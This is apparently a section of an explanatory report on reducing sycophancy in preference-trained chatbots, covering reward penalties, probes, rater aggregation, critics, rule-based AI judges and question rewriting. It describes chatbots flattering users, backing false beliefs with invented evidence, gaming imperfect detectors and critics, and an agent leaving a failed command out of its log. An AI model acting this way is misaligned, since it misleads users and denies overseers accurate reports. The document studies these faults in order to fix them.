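The most exact proposal comes from Shapira and colleagues, whose analysis explains how training turns a 60% preference for agreement into a chatbot that agrees 65% of the time. On prompts where the user holds a false belief, they subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every reply that endorses it:

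$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, A(x,y)$$

$A$ is 1 if the reply agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. They set λ to the smallest value that stops the trained model from agreeing more often than the starting model did:

$$\lambda^{\star} = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

As before, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights $e^{\beta r}$ of agreeing and correcting replies. In the 60% example, $m_1$ is $e^{0.405\beta}$ and $m_0$ is 1, so λ is 0.405 at any optimization pressure. With that penalty, agreeing and correcting replies earn the same reward, and the model still agrees with the founder 20% of the time after training.

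The penalty doesn't always equal the difference in average reward. In the earlier case, every agreeing reply scores 1, and corrections score 0 except for one in twenty that scores 3. The averages differ by 0.85, but λ is only 0.33 at β = 1 because the excellent corrections already make the model agree less often. At β = 2, λ is zero. A developer who changes the optimization pressure therefore has to recalculate the penalty.

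Shapira and colleagues prove that, among models that agree no more often than the starting model, this one is closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary training would have produced. The aim is to keep whatever else the model learned from raters, such as clear writing.

The constraint only holds agreement at its starting rate, so any sycophancy from earlier stages of training remains. It also limits only how often the model agrees. Every agreeing reply loses the same amount of reward, so their ranking doesn't change. If a reply that cites an invented survey scores a point above one that offers plain praise, training at β = 5 still multiplies its frequency relative to the plain one by about 148. The founder would get reply B no more often than before, but it would be more convincing.

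A separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. The single penalty controls only the average rate of agreement. Suppose raters lean toward agreement by 0.405 on half the prompts and against it by 0.405 on the other half, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time on both. At β = 5, a shared penalty of 0.22 keeps the average at 20%, but agreement rises to 39% on the first half and falls to 1% on the second.

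Either version requires the developer to know which beliefs are false. But "My plan is ready" is a judgment, and a founder can be wrong about it without stating a false fact. The penalty as Shapira and colleagues define it would miss many such cases. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues for a definition that covers them, under which a reply is sycophantic if it puts affirming the user ahead of independent judgment or appropriate correction, even if nobody has said anything untrue.

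The correction also depends on a reliable detector of agreement. The founder may only hint at her view, and a reply can endorse it by choosing which facts to mention. The researchers warn that any practical detector will make errors, and that training against it may teach the model to exploit them. They prove that their correction is the smallest one that works, but they haven't trained a chatbot with it to see whether it preserves the other benefits of preference training.

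### An earlier test on poems

Papadatos and Freedman did test a similar penalty two years earlier, in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a probe on the reward model's internal activity to tell sycophantic answers from others, using two sets of multiple-choice questions and two sets of open-ended ones. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward, scaled so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the reward did.

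The test reused the 2023 comparison of a chatbot's comments with and without the user's opinion, this time with 300 poems and the chatbot OpenChat-3.5. The score was how often the comment became more positive when the user liked the poem, minus how often it did so when the user disliked it. A chatbot that ignored the user's opinion would score about zero, and one that always followed it would score 100%.

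The researchers then applied best-of-N selection with up to 32 comments per prompt. As the number of candidates rose, the influence of the user's opinion grew with the original reward model but shrank with the penalty.

This supports the basic idea, but the experiment selected among replies and didn't train a chatbot on the new reward. Papadatos and Freedman also didn't measure whether the comments got worse in other ways, and they note that probes can be brittle. In one of their examples, a model was asked whether it is better to keep to your values or adapt them to avoid conflict, and the probe scored "authenticity" and "integrity" among the least sycophantic words in its answer. They take this as a sign that the probe works, but a chatbot trained hard to lower its sycophancy score might learn to use such words while still telling people what they want to hear.

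A penalty can also reduce agreement when the user is right. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a related technique that shifts a chatbot's internal activity away from a direction associated with sycophancy. The shift cut the model's agreement with correct statements of hard fact from 100% to 70% under neutral prompts, but the drop was only 3% when prompts cast the model as a casual friend. A developer who checked for this side effect only in friendly conversation would have missed most of it.

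### When a correction feeds another bias

Raters have several biases, and correcting one may increase the reward that training can gain from another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with length bias in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning against a public reward model, subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a reply, and ran each setting four times.

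| Measure | No length penalty | Largest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The replies became shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Training without the length penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Scores on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues explain that expressing doubt takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and that reward models already favor a confident tone.

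They also show why the usual checks miss this. Developers tend to check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of replies, but training optimizes replies that the chatbot writes itself. In the simplest version of their argument, the reward adds up three features of a reply, which we can call length, confidence and accuracy, and only accuracy has real value. The developer removes the reward for length. If the features follow a normal distribution in the starting model's replies, training then changes the other two by

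$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{confidence}) \qquad \Delta_{\text{accuracy}} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{accuracy})$$

Both covariances come from the starting model's own replies. If its longer replies tend to be more accurate, the correction makes the trained model less accurate, and if they tend to be less accurate, it helps. Scores on a fixed set of replies are the same in both cases, and Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the developer knows the true value of every reply in the set.

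Published methods have run into the same problem. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested one that adjusts rewards to remove their link with length. Across prompts, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a chatbot chooses among replies to the same prompt, and when the researchers compared such replies on a test of general instructions, all four of the leading reward models now favored shorter ones. In three of them, this bias was stronger than the original length bias, whichever direction that had run. With one reward model, the correction also lowered the accuracy of best-of-N selection on math problems by 3.6 points. The researchers then surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough to show it had removed a bias without creating another.

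The researchers' training experiment corrected only length, in one small model, and didn't significantly change how often the model gave in to users. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment with an agreement penalty. The researchers also measured 14,375 replies to forum posts whose writers other readers had judged to be at fault. Replies that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for the model and the prompt. By the formula above, penalizing agreement would then make replies somewhat longer, which a training experiment could check. Longer replies also moved opinions further in the persuasion experiments, although 125 characters is only about twenty words.

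They advise developers to train a chatbot on the corrected reward, or at least use it to pick the best of several replies, and then measure length, confidence and sycophancy together. They recommend doing this with at least two different starting models.

### Changing who rates and how

Developers can also try to collect better ratings, for example from people who didn't write the prompts. The evidence for this is that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a 20-point gap between Chatbot Arena visitors and crowd workers in how much they favored agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims, but that gap has other possible explanations. The crowd workers also may not have been fully independent. Their instructions asked them to choose as if they had written the request, which may have given them some of the author's wish to hear good news.

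Independent raters can still prefer the kinder reply or share the user's misconception. A rater who knows nothing about start-ups is also less able than the founder to notice that the profit forecast leaves something out.

A second option is to combine several raters, which reduces random mistakes but can strengthen a shared bias. If each rater prefers the agreeing reply 60% of the time, that reply wins 68% of majority votes among five raters. A chatbot trained on those majority labels at β = 5 agrees 92% of the time instead of 65%. If the developer trains on all five judgments separately, agreement stays at 65%, and the extra raters only make the estimate more precise. Majority voting helps when most raters are right. If each prefers the agreeing reply only 40% of the time, the vote cuts agreement after training from 3% to about 0.5%.

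Majority voting would help least with misconceptions like the harder ones in the 2023 experiment, because asking more people doesn't help much with a mistake that most of them make.

A third option is to give the rater a critique. Before the founder rates reply B, a second model could point out that the forecast omits the cost of finding customers. The benefit depends on how often the critic finds the fault. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time without a critique and 30% of the time after reading a correct one.

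| How the developer gets each label | Chance that the agreeing reply wins | Agreement after training at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 60% | 65% |
| Majority vote of five raters | 68% | 92% |
| One rater, with a critic that finds the fault a quarter of the time | 52.5% | 29% |
| One rater, with a critic that finds the fault half the time | 45% | 8% |

*Illustrative figures, starting from a model that agrees 20% of the time.*

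In this example the critic has to find the fault at least a third of the time to stop agreement from growing. The figures are only arithmetic, and the real effect of a critique on a rater could be much smaller. The rater reads the critique before judging, so it can sway her too. If developers train the critic on how convincing people find it, the critic can earn reward for objections that sound good but are wrong. And it can't point out a failed command that an agent left out of the log unless it sees more than the rater does.

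### Judges that work from written rules

Developers can replace human raters with an AI judge, which doesn't need to feel supported by a reply and can be given written rules for what to reward. Shapira and colleagues see their results as an argument for this approach, because explicit rules might avoid the biases of human raters.

Written rules don't remove the problem. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used Google's open model Gemma to compare replies under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document of principles that explicitly discourages sycophancy. It then fitted a reward model that scores a reply on a list of named behaviors, each with its own weight. The weight on sycophancy came out positive, so the reward model favored sycophancy despite the constitution.

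Because the weights are visible, the researchers could correct this directly. They refitted the model, requiring a weight of zero or more for every desirable behavior and zero or less for every undesirable one. Penalizing sycophancy made the ratings less sensitive to whether the user had said they approved of the text. The method corrects only faults that someone has listed. It may be safer in one respect, since a reward model has less room to learn a bias that depends on information the list leaves out. But the list can't leave out the user's opinion entirely if it is used to detect flattery.

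Two judges can also apply the same rules very differently. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score the same replies on a written scale from 0 to 15, covering excessive agreement, flattery and three related faults. Claude gave higher scores throughout. The difference was 1.44 on the study's statistical scale, so the odds of Claude scoring a reply above any given level were about four times as high as GPT-5's. A constant difference like this wouldn't affect training, which depends only on how replies to the same prompt compare, but it does affect any claim that a chatbot is sycophantic or safe, because the score depends on the judge.

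When a question has a known answer, developers can reward correctness directly, without a judge of quality. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to three models of about seven billion parameters, using prompts in which the user challenges a correct answer or states a wrong one. The model earned a reward for a correct final answer, plus a smaller one for each reasoning step that made it more certain of the right answer. The paper reports improvements in truthfulness of 31.9% to 46.4%.

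The method was partly a response to earlier fixes that had made models reject users' correct statements and stubbornly defend wrong answers. The founder's test campaign will eventually produce a correct answer, but her question about whether the plan is ready may never have one. Training on checked answers doesn't always help on other questions. In OLMo 3, the training stage that relied mainly on automatic checks increased the model's agreement with users' opinions the most.

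### Turning the user's view into a question

The remedies above change the reward, but Dubois and her co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute mainly studied one that changes how the user's view reaches the chatbot. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable subjects, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements that varied in how certain the user sounded, whether the user spoke in the first person, and whether the statement affirmed or denied the claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version ten times.

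Answers to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the judges' sycophancy scale. Sycophancy also rose with the user's certainty, from plain statements to "I believe" to "I am convinced", and was higher when the prompt was in the first person than when it described what "the user" believed.

The researchers then tried rewriting statements as questions before the chatbot answered, and compared this with telling it not to be sycophantic.

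| What the chatbot received | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| The user's statement | 1.13 |
| The statement, with an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The statement, with an instruction to restate it as a question and answer that | 0.16 |
| Only a question, which another model had written from the statement | −0.55 |

*Effects on the study's statistical scale; lower means less sycophantic.*

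The last method cut the odds of a higher sycophancy score to about a fifth, while the plain instruction nearly halved them. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped less than either, lowering the estimate only from 1.42 to 1.19. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), third-person wording reduced sycophancy in every model tested, so the direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size.

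Direct instructions may be less dependable than the table suggests. In *SWAY* (2026), their effect varied widely between models, and they sometimes increased sycophancy. It worked better in most cases to prompt models to reason about how they would answer if the user had taken a different position. But this made Claude Haiku, which already tended to resist users' views, disagree even more.

Question rewriting is easy and needs no access to the reward model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary for general readers, points out that users can do it themselves by asking whether something is true instead of saying they believe it. However, the experiment used single replies to artificial prompts, and half of all scores were 1 or lower out of 15, so there was little strong flattery to remove. The topics had no settled answers, so the results can't show whether the replies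 became more accurate. Dubois and colleagues also warn that rewriting may change what the user meant or remove reassurance that someone needs. If the founder writes that she is convinced the plan is ready and will send it tonight, a question about the plan alone would leave out the deadline.

Rewriting also doesn't change the founder's preferences. If the developer keeps training on her ratings, the answer she hoped for will still get a higher rating. A chatbot given only the question can't tell from her wording which answer that is, so it can't tailor its reply to her as easily. But most people who ask whether their plan is ready probably hope that it is, and a reward model can learn that from many founders' ratings without any information about this one.
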